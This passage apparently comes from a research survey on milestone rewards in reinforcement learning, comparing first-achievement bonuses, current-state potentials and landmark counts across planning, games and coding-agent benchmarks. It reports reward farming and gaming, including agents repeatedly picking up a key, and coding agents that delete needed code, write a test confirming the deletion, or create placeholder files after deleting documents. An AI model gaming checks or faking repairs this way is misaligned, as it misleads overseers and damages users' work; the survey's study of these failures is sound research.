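Many of these attempts never fully recovered. With Claude Opus 5.5, 66.7% of attempts ended with every test passing. In 55.8% of attempts, the model passed every request's tests at the first try and never broke anything, so at most 10.9% broke a test and still ended with everything passing. At least half of the attempts in which something broke therefore ended with a failing test. For Kimi K3, the same calculation gives at least three quarters.

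Losses are therefore much more common here than in ALFWorld, where DARS gave about one negative reward per ten attempts. If a designer treated each request as a milestone and each chain as an episode, the two milestone rules would often give different rewards. But Cuadron and Gupta trained no agents, so we cannot tell from their results which rule would reduce the damage.

*RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code from software projects, found that progress and damage often occur together. All seven models tested caused previously passing test files to fail, in a total of 115 runs. In 72 of those runs, the agent also fixed at least one failing test file. A first-achievement bonus for passing test files would reward these fixes without penalizing the damage.

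In one *RepoClean* run, the agent deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote its own test to check that the interface was gone. That test passed, but a test file that had previously worked now failed. A current-state potential would catch this damage only if it used the original tests.

### Repairs that earn nothing

After an agent loses a milestone, the first-achievement bonus gives it no reason to regain that milestone unless a new milestone depends on it. Suppose an agent breaks a service and could fix it with five commands. All five earn 0, so an agent with little time left does better to leave the service broken and work on something new. With a current-state potential, the command that restores the service earns +1. The other four earn nothing themselves but lead to that reward.

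Agents seldom repair their mistakes without help. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of failing tests. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code, so the damage also made later work harder.

An agent has to notice damage before it can repair it. In the table above, a single message that verification had failed raised the repair rate to about double or more for each of the four models. A reward, by contrast, can only change how the agent behaves in later episodes, for example by making it more likely to rerun old tests before submitting. Repair is also risky. Giving agents a chance to fix their mistakes raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of chains in which a passing test broke.

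Rewarding repairs also requires checks that can detect fake ones. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally deleted the financial documents it was supposed to process. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice table by hand. The attempt scored zero. If a milestone check tested only for the file names, a current-state potential would subtract a point for the deletion and give it back for the placeholders. A first-achievement bonus would neither penalize the deletion nor reward the placeholders.

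### When only the final reward opposes damage

With a first-achievement bonus, often only the reward for finishing the task discourages lasting damage. In group-relative training, that reward has no effect when every attempt in the group fails.

Suppose success earns 1 and four milestones earn up to 0.25 in total, as in Tev. In a group of eight attempts, one reaches all four milestones, permanently destroys three of them and fails. The other seven stop after two milestones and lose neither. In a second version of the group, one of those seven goes on to succeed. The table shows the score GRPO gives the destructive attempt.

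| Rest of the group | Score with first-achievement bonus | Score with current-state potential |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | −0.08 | −0.52 |
| Every attempt fails | +2.65 | −2.65 |

When every attempt in a group fails, the first-achievement bonus strongly reinforces the destructive attempt. If one attempt succeeds, the destructive attempt scores slightly below average, but the attempts that stopped halfway and damaged nothing still score worse, at −0.42. Groups without a success are common early in training on a hard task, so the bonus would often reinforce destructive attempts at that stage.

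### Farming

The main argument for rewarding a milestone only once is that it prevents reward farming. An agent can farm rewards when the designer rewards every gain but doesn't penalize losses, as with the MineRL furnace bug and the Pokémon healing reward.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *AI Finds A Way*, from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents earned rewards for reducing the health or shields of enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of destroying the units. Either milestone rule would have removed the incentive to do this, by rewarding each point of damage only once or by subtracting reward as the shields recovered.

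Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested repeated and one-time rewards in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a fixed bonus for every event, including repeats, the agents farmed the bonus in all 20 training runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. With a bonus paid once per event, all 20 runs solved the task and none farmed. The contrast is very large, but the two sets of runs came from different rounds of the project, so other differences may have contributed.

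### Rewards written by language models

The same problem can arise when a language model writes the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models write rewards as short Python functions. Each function can keep a record of whether it has already given a bonus, which resets at the start of every episode. They note that a one-time bonus avoids giving the bonus repeatedly but can still change which route an agent tends to take. A bonus at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for making the episode longer.

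One reward function for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point, about as much as solving the task. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

Another reward function gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 45 steps earned as much as both milestones together. In a short training run, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The language model then removed the reward for holding the key and added one for getting farther across the grid than before, and success in the next short run rose to 67%. After two more revisions and a longer training run, success reached 99%. The final function still had the one-time bonuses. Because the model changed several things, we can't attribute the whole improvement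 to removing the repeated reward.

Across ten training runs, agents solved DoorKey 2.3% of the time without added rewards, 58.3% with the language model's first reward function and 97.6% with its revised one. Only the revision prompt warned against rewards at every step. In a later comparison, Wang, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same guidance from the start, including the advice to prefer one-time milestones. Agents then succeeded 79.2% of the time with the first function and 94.6% with the revised one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers never tested a reward that subtracts points when progress is lost, so these results support avoiding repeated rewards but not choosing the first-achievement bonus over the current-state potential.

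### An underwater robot that can cross a milestone twice

A designer can also leave room for farming by omitting one condition. *Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Mari, Nawaf and Drap, 2025) trains an underwater robot to cross an area with about ten obstacles. The robot earns a reward for every step that takes it closer to the exit, with no penalty for moving back, and a bonus for crossing each of three milestones, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way.

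The published formula does not limit these bonuses to the first crossing. A robot could move back across the halfway line, then cross it again and earn another bonus. It can turn by up to 45 degrees per step, so it could complete a circle in eight steps. With Mari and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, circling forever would be worth about three halfway bonuses, plus the rewards for moving forward on each lap.

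The paper does not report the robot circling indefinitely. In 100 test episodes, the robot reached the exit 55 times, hit an obstacle 17 times and left the area 28 times. The software may also contain a check that the formula leaves out.

### Whether farming favours the bonus

The current-state potential also prevents this kind of farming, so farming is not in itself a reason to prefer the first-achievement bonus.

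However, another of Metoyer's experiments suggests that paying once may be safer when progress fades gradually. The agent had three "needs" that grew at every step, and it could relieve one of them by picking up an object. Its reward was the fall in a combined score of these needs, so repeated pick-ups could not raise its total reward above a fixed limit. But when the needs grew quickly, the agents in 18 of 20 DoorKey runs learned to pick up the key repeatedly, although solving the task would have earned more. None did when the needs grew slowly, and in a second task no run ended in farming, however fast the needs grew.

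These agents received no immediate penalty for dropping the key, because the needs grew regardless of what they did. With ordinary milestones, a current-state potential penalizes the agent on the step when it loses one. But a milestone that slowly decays by itself could produce a similar pattern, with an immediate reward for each repair and a penalty spread over many steps.

### Checks that are sometimes wrong

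Occasional checker mistakes cause more lasting errors with a first-achievement bonus than with a current-state potential. Suppose a milestone is false throughout a 50-step episode, but each check has an independent 1% chance of reporting it as true. The agent wrongly receives the one-point bonus with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and never loses it. With a current-state potential that is kept at the end of the episode, only the last check affects the total, so the risk is 1%. Earlier errors add a point and then remove it, which makes the rewards for individual steps noisier. A designer could reduce the bonus's risk to about 0.5% by requiring two positive checks in a row. This would not help if the checker kept making the same mistake, like one detector in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) that wrongly treats a particular square as possibly containing gold. Both rules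 would then give credit for a milestone the agent never reached.

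## Temporary losses that a task requires

A current-state potential penalizes every loss, even one the agent must cause to finish the task, such as stopping a service before upgrading it. An agent trained with the potential might therefore learn to avoid a necessary step and stay in a state that scores well but leaves the task unfinished.

### A puzzle with three blocks

The Sussman anomaly is a small puzzle of this kind that Gerald Sussman described in the early days of automated planning. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on top of A. The agent moves one block at a time and cannot move a block with another on top of it. It has to build a tower with A on B and B on C, so the obvious milestones are "A is on B" and "B is on C".

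Early planning programs worked on one goal at a time, but here the most direct way to achieve either goal interferes with the other. The table shows the reward that a current-state potential gives, with γ = 1, for both of these direct attempts and for the shortest solution.

| Move | "A is on B" first | Reward | "B is on C" first | Reward | Shortest solution | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
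| 1 | C to the table | 0 | B onto C | +1 | C to the table | 0 |
| 2 | A onto B | +1 | B to the table | −1 | B onto C | +1 |
| 3 | A to the table | −1 | C to the table | 0 | A onto B | +1 |
| 4 | B onto C | +1 | B onto C | +1 | – | – |
| 5 | A onto B | +1 | A onto B | +1 | – | – |
| Total | | 2 | | 2 | | 2 |

The shortest solution never loses a milestone, so the puzzle requires a loss only after a wrong move. If the agent puts B on C while C is still on A, it has to take B off again to reach A.

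Both milestone rules encourage that wrong move, since putting B onto C immediately earns +1 under either. They differ at the second move, where taking B back off C loses a point under the current-state potential but loses nothing under the first-achievement bonus.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Richard Korf called subgoals serializable if an agent can achieve them in some order without undoing an earlier one. When milestones are non-serializable, every solution temporarily undoes at least one of them. For example, people who solve a Rubik's Cube layer by layer repeatedly disturb a finished layer to place the next pieces, then restore it.

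The server migration doesn't require a temporary loss. An agent that copies the data, installs the configuration and only then starts the service never has to shut it down. But if the service is already running when the job begins, as in an upgrade, every solution includes an outage.

### What a detour costs

With γ = 1, restarting a service pays back the whole penalty for stopping it. Discounting changes this if the designer pays the plain change, Φ(next) − Φ(now). Suppose the agent stops a service and restarts it 50 steps later, with γ = 0.99. Discounted to the moment of the shutdown, the two rewards add up to

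−1 + 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ −0.39

An outage of 10 steps costs about 0.10, and one of 200 steps costs about 0.87.

These losses can make an agent refuse a worthwhile upgrade. Suppose the agent restores the service and completes a new milestone, both L steps after the shutdown. Its discounted reward is −1 + 2 × 0.99^L, which is negative when L is 69 or more. Unless some other reward makes up the difference, the agent earns more by leaving the old version running.

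Rearranging the discounted sum shows where the cost comes from. In an episode that never ends, the plain changes add up to

−Φ(start) + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …)

With γ = 0.99, this is the same as giving the agent a reward equal to 1% of its potential at every step. Each step of an outage therefore reduces the agent's reward by up to a hundredth of a point per lost milestone.

The shaping formula, γΦ(next) − Φ(now), removes this disadvantage. With a single milestone and the same 50-step outage, the agent gets −1 for the shutdown, nothing while the service is down, and 0.99 for the restart, which is worth 0.99⁵¹ after discounting, for a total of −0.401. An agent that keeps the service running gets 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at each of the 51 steps, which also adds up to −0.401 after discounting. The totals match because the small penalties the agent avoids while the service is down exactly offset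 what it loses by getting its point back later.

### When the agent does not see the recovery

The shaping formula helps only if the training algorithm takes later rewards into account, and ViStep-RL's algorithm does not. In the block puzzle, an agent trained this way could put B onto C on the first move and never take it off.

Heavy discounting can have a similar effect. Pleines and colleagues trained their Pokémon agent with γ = 0.997. They describe this as an effective horizon of about 333 steps, but defeating Brock, the first gym leader, took more than 3,000. In one experiment where the agent chose its own starting creature, it consistently picked Charmander, even though Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. It could reach Charmander one step sooner, so it got the reward for choosing earlier.

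With this discount factor, waiting one more step for a reward of 2 lowers its value by 0.006. The reward of 2 for defeating Brock, 3,000 steps away, is worth only about 0.0002 at the start. The agent loses no milestone here, but the same discounting would make it ignore the benefits of an outage if they came much later. The shaping formula cancels the penalty for the outage itself, but the task's own rewards are still worth less the further away they are.

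An agent may also fail to finish what it starts. Let p be the probability that an agent completes an upgrade after stopping the service. Suppose a completed upgrade earns one point overall, and an agent that fails leaves the service down with nothing installed. With γ = 1 and the terminal potential kept, the expected rewards for starting the upgrade are

- **First-achievement bonus:** p
- **Current-state potential:** p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

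Under the current-state potential, starting the upgrade has a positive expected reward only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. Early in training, the agent might succeed in one attempt out of ten, for an expected reward of −0.8 under the potential and +0.1 under the bonus. The potential would discourage the shutdown before the agent had learned the rest of the procedure, and an agent that stops shutting services down gets no practice at restarting them. A designer could start some training episodes in the middle of an outage, so that the agent learns to restart the service before it learns to shut it down.

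Setting the terminal potential to zero also removes this bias, but group-relative training then gets no useful signal from the milestones.

The caution is reasonable near a real deadline, since an agent with little time left should not take down a service that people are using. It becomes a problem if training episodes are shorter than the jobs the agent will later do.

### Rewards for getting closer than ever before

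In navigation, a designer can avoid penalizing detours by rewarding the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before. This is the best-so-far count applied to distance. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal, walks into a dead end 6 metres from the goal, backs out to 9 metres and then goes around a wall to the goal. At one point per metre, rewarding every change in distance gives +4, −3 and +9 for the three moves, while the closest-so-far rule gives +4, 0 and +6.

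Backing out isn't penalized under the closest-so-far rule, but the robot gets no guidance until it is within 6 metres again. A potential based on walking distance around the wall would work better, because leaving the dead end would count as progress.

The Pokémon agent's exploration reward also doesn't penalize backtracking. The agent receives 0.005 for each map position it visits for the first time in an episode, and revisiting a position adds and subtracts nothing. Pleines and colleagues started most of their experiments after an early errand that requires backtracking, in which the player fetches a parcel from the next town and brings it home. In the experiment where the agent chose its starting creature, it also had to complete this errand, and it went on to defeat Brock in 79% of episodes. The agent was also rewarded for completing steps of quests, so the lack of a penalty for backtracking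 was only part of the reason it succeeded.

*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) uses a best-so-far rule to train a humanoid robot to climb platforms up to 0.8 metres high, about 114% of its leg length. The training program records the highest the robot has raised its lower body and the farthest forward it has moved its centre of mass. At each step until the robot completes the climb, it gets a penalty of 4 for each record it fails to beat.

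Under this rule, the robot gets the same reward for stepping back as for standing still. A detour still lowers its total reward because of the time it takes, including the steps needed to cover the same ground again. The reward doesn't depend on the size of an improvement, so the robot has little reason to rush. In a recorded climb, its torso paused near the edge of the platform while it lifted and placed its leading leg, and then moved forward again. The robot completed 98.8% of 1,000 simulated climbs and 44 of 45 real ones.

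The program also gives the best-so-far values to the part of the algorithm that estimates future rewards, since those rewards depend on them.

Wang, Leng and colleagues compared their rule with one that gave a fixed reward at every step where the robot improved on its previous position. Robots trained with the fixed reward learned to retreat abruptly from the platform and then advance slowly, over and over. The fixed-reward rule did not penalize retreating, so its failure is not evidence against current-state potentials.

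### The Pokémon agent that avoided healing

GamesRadar reported that Peter Whidden's earlier agent avoided Pokémon Centers after losing reward for storing creatures there. Taking the creatures out again would have restored the party's total level. The loss was also unnecessary, because healing the party doesn't require storing anything. A temporary loss can therefore discourage more than the action that caused it. By avoiding the Centers, the agent also missed the healing it needed.

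In the later study by Pleines and colleagues, which Whidden co-wrote, the level score is half a point per level up to a party total of 22, and an eighth of a point per level after that. If a designer rewarded the change in this score, the agent would lose 2.5 points by storing a level-5 creature from a party with a total of 22 or less. That is more than the 2 points it gets for completing a quest event, and as much as it gets for healing one creature from zero to full health.

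A designer could fix this by rewarding the agent only when the party's total level exceeds its previous best. Another option is to keep the current-state potential but also count stored creatures, since the player still owns them. Storing a creature would then not change the score, while releasing it would still lower it. In the later study, agents trained without the level reward reached 4.6 of 7 milestones on average, compared with 4.2 for agents trained with it, so the level reward may not have been worth including.

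### Landmarks that are needed again

Automated planning offers a way to ignore some losses and count others. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal and that won its track of the 2008 International Planning Competition. LAMA estimates how far a state is from the goal by counting landmarks. A landmark is a condition that must be true at some point in every solution, so it resembles a mandatory milestone.

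LAMA "accepts" a landmark when it becomes true, provided that LAMA has already accepted every landmark ordered before it. An accepted landmark stays accepted, even if it later becomes false. LAMA counts it as needed again if it is false now and either

- it is part of the goal, or
- it must be true immediately before some other landmark that LAMA has not yet accepted.

The landmarks still to be achieved are then

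L(s, π) = (L \ Accepted) ∪ NeededAgain

where L is the set of all landmarks, s is the current state and π is the sequence of actions so far. The number of landmarks in this set is LAMA's estimate of the remaining distance. Subtracting it from the total number of landmarks gives a potential that rises with progress:

Φ = |Accepted| − |NeededAgain|

This is a history potential, and a designer can use it in the shaping formula like any other.

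Richter and Westphal give the example of a box that must travel by truck to an airport and then by plane to another city. The landmark "the box is at the airport" becomes false when the agent loads the box into the plane, but the potential does not fall because the landmark is no longer needed. If the truck drives the box away from the airport before the agent loads it into the plane, the landmark is needed again and the potential drops by one.

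In the server migration, all three milestones are part of the goal, so the agent must regain any it loses. Without orderings, Φ equals the number of milestones the agent currently holds, so the agent still loses a point for the necessary shutdown.

LAMA's orderings change this. If achieving landmark A requires making landmark B false, and B must be true afterwards, LAMA calls it "reasonable" to achieve A before B. Here, A is the installed configuration and B is the running service. LAMA would also treat "the service is stopped" as a landmark, because it must be true immediately before the agent installs the configuration. The table shows the rewards with γ = 1 as we add the ordering and the extra landmark.

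| Step | What the agent does | No orderings | Configuration ordered before service | "Service is stopped" added as a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts the service | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Copies the data | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | Shuts the service down | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | Installs the configuration | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | Restarts the service | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the last column, the agent loses a point for starting the service too early and earns it back by shutting the service down. The same rules help in the block puzzle. The agent loses a point if it puts B onto C at the first move, because C must be clear before the agent can uncover A. It earns a point for moving C to the table.

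LAMA finds its landmarks and orderings automatically from a formal description of what each action requires and changes. A designer who trains agents on real servers rarely has such a description and would have to write the orderings by hand. The designer should also keep a separate reward for success, because an agent that achieves landmarks in an unexpected order can reach the goal before the program has accepted them all.

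Some tasks require the agent to lose and regain the same milestone several times, such as restarting a service after each of three updates. LAMA's count does not account for these repeats in advance. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) handles them by first calculating how many times the agent must achieve each landmark and counting each time as separate progress. When an agent trains on several tasks at once, a task with more landmarks can also give more reward. *Scaling-up Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search with Landmarks* (2022), which adds up landmark counts over several planning problems, suggests dividing by the number of landmarks, although the imbalance had no visible effect in its experiments.

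Landmark counting can also reward an agent for leaving a job half done. Suppose the service is already running and the agent has to install a new configuration. The running service does not count at first, because the new configuration comes before it in the ordering. The table shows the total reward for an episode that ends at each point, if the program keeps the terminal potential.

| Where the agent stops | First-achievement bonus | Current-state potential | Landmark count |
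|---|---|---|---|
| Before doing anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After stopping the service | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| After installing the configuration | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| After restarting the service | +1 | +1 | +3 |

The landmark count rewards every step of the upgrade, so the agent's reward never drops along the way. But an agent that stops the service and gives up earns more than one that leaves it running. This does no harm in planning, where LAMA searches through simulated states and nobody acts until it has found a complete plan. An agent working on a real server, however, takes the service down as soon as it issues the stop command.

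## Experiments that compare the rules

The earlier analysis of these rules is based mostly on their formulas, and few experiments test what agents learn under them. There seems to be no published experiment that compares the first-achievement bonus with the change in held count while keeping everything else the same. The two closest studies each replace one of these rules with a similar one, and their results point in opposite directions.

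### Nine planning domains

Shuhailo and colleagues trained agents on problems from the 2023 International Planning Competition. In each problem, the agent has to reach a state where every goal on a list holds at once. The researchers compared nine reward rules, using the same neural network and training algorithm (PPO) for nearly all of them. They trained three times with each rule and counted how many problems the agents solved, with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt. The agents trained on the same problems they were scored on, so the study doesn't measure how well they handle new ones.

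The table shows the percentage of problems solved under four of the rules. One rule gives the change in the held count H as reward, and another rewards only rises in the best-so-far count M. A third gives the final held count as a single reward at the end. The last adds a potential based on an estimate of the remaining cost. The second column follows from the standard definitions of the domains.

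| Domain | Can the agent undo a goal? | Change in H | Rise in M | End only | Estimated remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Yes | 60.7 | 50.5 | 62.9 | 70.2 |
| Ferry | Yes | 6.6 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Floortile | No | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Miconic | No | 12.5 | 12.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Rovers | No | 52.0 | 53.4 | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Satellite | Some goals | 68.9 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
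| Sokoban | Yes | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Spanner | No | 76.9 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 79.9 |
| Transport | Yes | 71.4 | 30.7 | 71.4 | 72.7 |
| Average | | 39.5 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the change in H led to a solve rate 6.9 percentage points higher than rewarding rises in M did. About two thirds of that gap comes from Transport, where trucks deliver packages. Without Transport, the averages are 35.5% for H and 32.9% for M. Blocks and Satellite account for most of the rest, but the results for M varied by 10 points or more between runs in both domains, so those differences could be due to chance. In the other six domains, the two rules are almost equal, at 25.8% and 25.3%.

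The end-only rule did about as well as the change in H. This is unsurprising when γ = 1, because both rules then rank attempts at the same problem by their final count. Shuhailo and colleagues trained with both γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, but their main table does not show which value they used for each result.

### Why paying for new records did worse

The study's stated aim was to reach the best possible state at any point in an attempt, with shorter attempts preferred in a tie. With γ = 1, the rewards for rises in M add up to exactly the improvement in the best state reached. The rule that rewards these rises therefore came closest to the stated aim, but it solved fewer problems than the rule that rewards the final state.

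Shuhailo and colleagues suggest that rewarding rises in M puts too little emphasis on the best overall solution and favours satisfying goals locally. They illustrate this by comparing the rewards along a single trajectory. The results give this explanation little support. The total reward is highest exactly when the agent satisfies every goal, and a general weakness of this kind should appear in more than one or two domains.

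Lost goals are a more likely cause. In Transport, each goal is to have a package at its destination, and a truck can pick up a package it has already delivered. The table shows the rewards that three rules give when this happens in a problem with two packages and γ = 1.

| What the truck does | First-achievement bonus | Rise in M | Change in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers package 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
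| Picks package 1 up again | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Delivers package 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Delivers package 1 again | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Rewarding increases in M does not penalize the mistake and gives no reward for delivering package 2 afterwards. An agent that often picks up delivered packages would get little feedback under this rule.

The results in the other domains fit this explanation. In the four domains where the agent cannot undo a goal, H and M are always equal, so the two rules give the same rewards. In these domains, agents rewarded for the change in H solved 35.9% of problems, and agents rewarded for rises in M solved 35.3%. In the five domains where the agent can undo at least some goals, they solved 42.4% and 30.5%, respectively.

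A rule that rewards the relative change in H shows the same pattern. It gives (2 − 1)/1 = +1 when the count rises from 1 to 2 and (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 when the count falls back to 1, so an agent gains a net 0.5 each time it loses a goal and restores it. This rule solved 36.2% of problems in the four domains without losses and 21.7% in the other five.

However, so did DPO, which learns from comparisons between whole attempts and does not reward or penalize individual gains and losses. It solved 36.8% and 12.9%. All nine methods scored between 34% and 38% in the four domains without losses, so training may make little difference there. The paper does not report how often agents undid goals under each rule, and those counts would help settle the question.

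In Blocks, an agent sometimes has to take apart a tower that already satisfies a goal. Rewarding the change in H solved more problems there than rewarding rises in M, even though penalizing losses should discourage this step. Rewarding reductions in the estimated remaining cost did best, at 70.2%. This estimate can improve when the agent takes apart a tower that is in the way, so the agent need not lose reward for a useful step. The advantage is uncertain with only three runs, and across all domains the estimated-cost rule beat the end-only reward by only 1.2 points. Its solutions in Rovers were also often much longer than those found by rewarding the change in H.

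### Subgoals in a maze, a pinball game and a robot task

Okudo and Yamada found evidence in favour of remembering past progress. They compared their history potential, which counts the subgoals reached so far, with a current-state potential that is positive only while the agent is at a subgoal.

They tested both rules in a maze of four rooms joined by hallways. Ten people each chose two subgoals, and many placed them in the hallways. In a second task, the agent had to steer a ball around obstacles. In a third, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target. All five people who chose subgoals for the robot gave the same two: reach a position from which it can grasp the object, then grasp it.

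The table shows how long training took to reach a given level of performance, measured in episodes for the maze and the ball and in epochs (batches of episodes) for the robot. Lower numbers are better.

| Task and target | History potential | History potential, random subgoals | No added reward | Potential only at a subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, solved in 100 steps | 18.8 | 18.7 | 27.7 | 175 |
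| Ball, goal reached in 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot, 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |
| Robot, 80% success | 156 | 185 | 187 | 200 |

In the maze, the potential that is positive only at a subgoal was significantly slower than the other three methods, which did not differ significantly from one another. Random subgoals worked as well as the ones people chose, which Okudo and Yamada attribute to about 65% of the random subgoals in the maze lying on a best route.

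With the ball, agents learned significantly faster using the history potential than using either the subgoal-only potential or no added reward. They learned slightly faster with the subgoal-only potential than with no added reward, though not significantly, so the subgoal-only potential does not always slow learning.

The robot results are less certain because Okudo and Yamada trained only ten times with each method. The robot reached 60% success significantly sooner with the history potential than with the subgoal-only potential, but the history potential's advantage over no added reward was not significant. At the end of training, success rates were 73% with the history potential, 63% with no added reward and 51% with the subgoal-only potential.

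The size of the rewards may explain why the subgoal-only potential did so badly in the maze. Okudo and Yamada set it to 0.01 at a subgoal, with γ = 0.99. An agent that enters a hallway with a subgoal earns 0.0099. It then loses 0.01 if it leaves, but only 0.0001 for each step it stays. An agent that stays forever also loses 0.01 in total after discounting, so the potential does not change which policy is best. But an agent whose value estimates start at zero receives the whole penalty for leaving at once, and needs many updates to learn the full penalty for staying.

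Many of these agents may never have learned to leave. At the end of training, they took an average of 552 steps in episodes limited to 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 455. Such a wide spread would be typical if about half of the runs solved the maze quickly and the rest ran out of steps.

### Reconciling the two studies

The kind of milestone could explain why the studies disagree. Penalizing the agent for losing a milestone is unhelpful in the maze, where the agent has to pass through a hallway and leave it, but useful in Transport, where a delivered package has to be at its destination at the end.

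This is an inference, since neither study varied the kind of milestone while keeping the task and algorithm fixed. The maze agents used SARSA, a simple algorithm that learns a value for each action in each position, whereas the planning agents used PPO with a neural network.

The rule that did badly in Transport also differs from the one that did well in the maze in how it records progress. An agent in the maze can be at only one subgoal at a time, so M would stay at 1 after the first hallway and add no reward for the second, whereas Okudo and Yamada's potential counts both. Neither study shows how a first-achievement bonus would perform in Transport.

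The robot task fits the explanation less well. Reaching the object is a means to an end, but the robot has to keep its grasp until it has moved the object. The subgoal-only potential also has the same value at either subgoal, so a robot that goes directly from reaching the object to grasping it gets no reward for the grasp. A held count could rise from 1 to 2 at that point, so this result is weak evidence about how well a held count would work.

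### When the best result can be saved

Rewarding new records makes more sense when the agent can keep its best result. In *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019) trained agents to split a network's nodes into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the greatest total weight. The agent can move nodes back and forth, and the program saves the best split found. The agent earns a reward when it beats its previous best, plus a small bonus for each new split that no single move can improve.

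On one set of random networks with 100 nodes, the agent's splits averaged 99% of the best known value. An earlier method, which could not reverse its choices, averaged 92%.

Barrett and colleagues also tested a version that rewarded the agent by the plain change in the split's value, and it did worse than the earlier method. But this version also removed six of the agent's seven observations, including how far the current split was from the best one, so the test does not show how much of the drop came from the reward.

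### Evidence from language agents

Studies with language agents tend to test only one kind of rule. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) scores attempts by what they reach for the first time, but only when every attempt in a group fails. Tev and ViStep-RL use current-state potentials instead.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also reward changes in the current state. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, where a typical task is to move one alarm and switch off the others. After every turn, the program reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete. The agent receives a reward of half the change in the share of checks passed, plus 1 for success. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on the main test, averaged over three training runs.

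| Training reward | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| Success and final progress, one score per attempt | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Success and progress, with added scores for each turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

The last two rows assign the same total reward to any given attempt, so the improvement from scoring turns separately comes from when the agent receives credit. The two milestone rules also differ in when they give credit during a temporary loss, so an experiment that compared only whole attempts could miss much of the difference between the rules.

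ProCredit counts only checks that fail at the start of a task. If the agent deletes an alarm that the user wanted to keep, the progress reward drops only if one of those checks covers the deletion.

### An experiment that would separate the rules

A decisive experiment would train otherwise identical agents with five rewards:

- success only
- success and the first-achievement bonus
- success and the change in the held count
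- success and rises in the best-so-far count
- success and the combined potential, which remembers events and means but checks whether conditions still hold

Every reward would use the same milestones and weights, keep the terminal potential and score each turn by the rewards from that turn onwards. All agents would see the same list of milestones already reached, so that none had extra information, and would train with γ = 1. Ma and colleagues found that raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved success by about 3, 10 and 13 points for their three model sizes, differences that could easily hide the effect of a milestone rule.

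The tasks should differ in the kind of loss but otherwise be similar. For example, researchers could write four versions of a server job.

| Version | What happens | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No losses | The agent cannot undo a milestone | No difference between the milestone rules |
| Lasting damage | A quick command completes one milestone but destroys another | The change in H works better than the first-achievement bonus |
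| Required outage | The agent must stop a running service to update it | The first-achievement bonus works better early in training |
| Used-up resource | The agent unpacks an archive and then deletes it | The first-achievement bonus and the combined potential work better than the change in H |

The version without losses is a control, so any difference between the milestone rules' results there would be due to chance or a flaw in the setup. The experiment should also vary the length of the required outage, since a longer outage gives the agent more chances to fail before it restores the service.

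Before training, researchers could check whether agents lose milestones often enough to compare the rules. They would record attempts by an untrained agent, calculate the rewards under each rule from the same records and count how often the rules rank the attempts differently. Even infrequent differences can affect training results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues stopped DARS from reducing credit for milestones that depend on a broken one. This changed the rewards in about 12% of recorded ALFWorld attempts for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, and success fell from 92.0% to 86.0%. They ran each setting only once, so chance may account for part of the drop.

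More training runs would make the results clearer. For the smallest model in ProCredit, success under several of the training methods had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs. With that much variation, an experiment needs about ten runs per reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. With three runs per reward, the true difference would have to be about 9 points for the same chance of detection.

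The main measure should be the share of attempts in which every required condition holds at the end. Researchers should also report how many milestones agents lose, how many they restore, and how often they begin and finish a required outage. Researchers could then tell whether a rule fails because agents cause damage or because they avoid necessary steps. Comparing agents by their training rewards would not help, because each rule defines progress differently.

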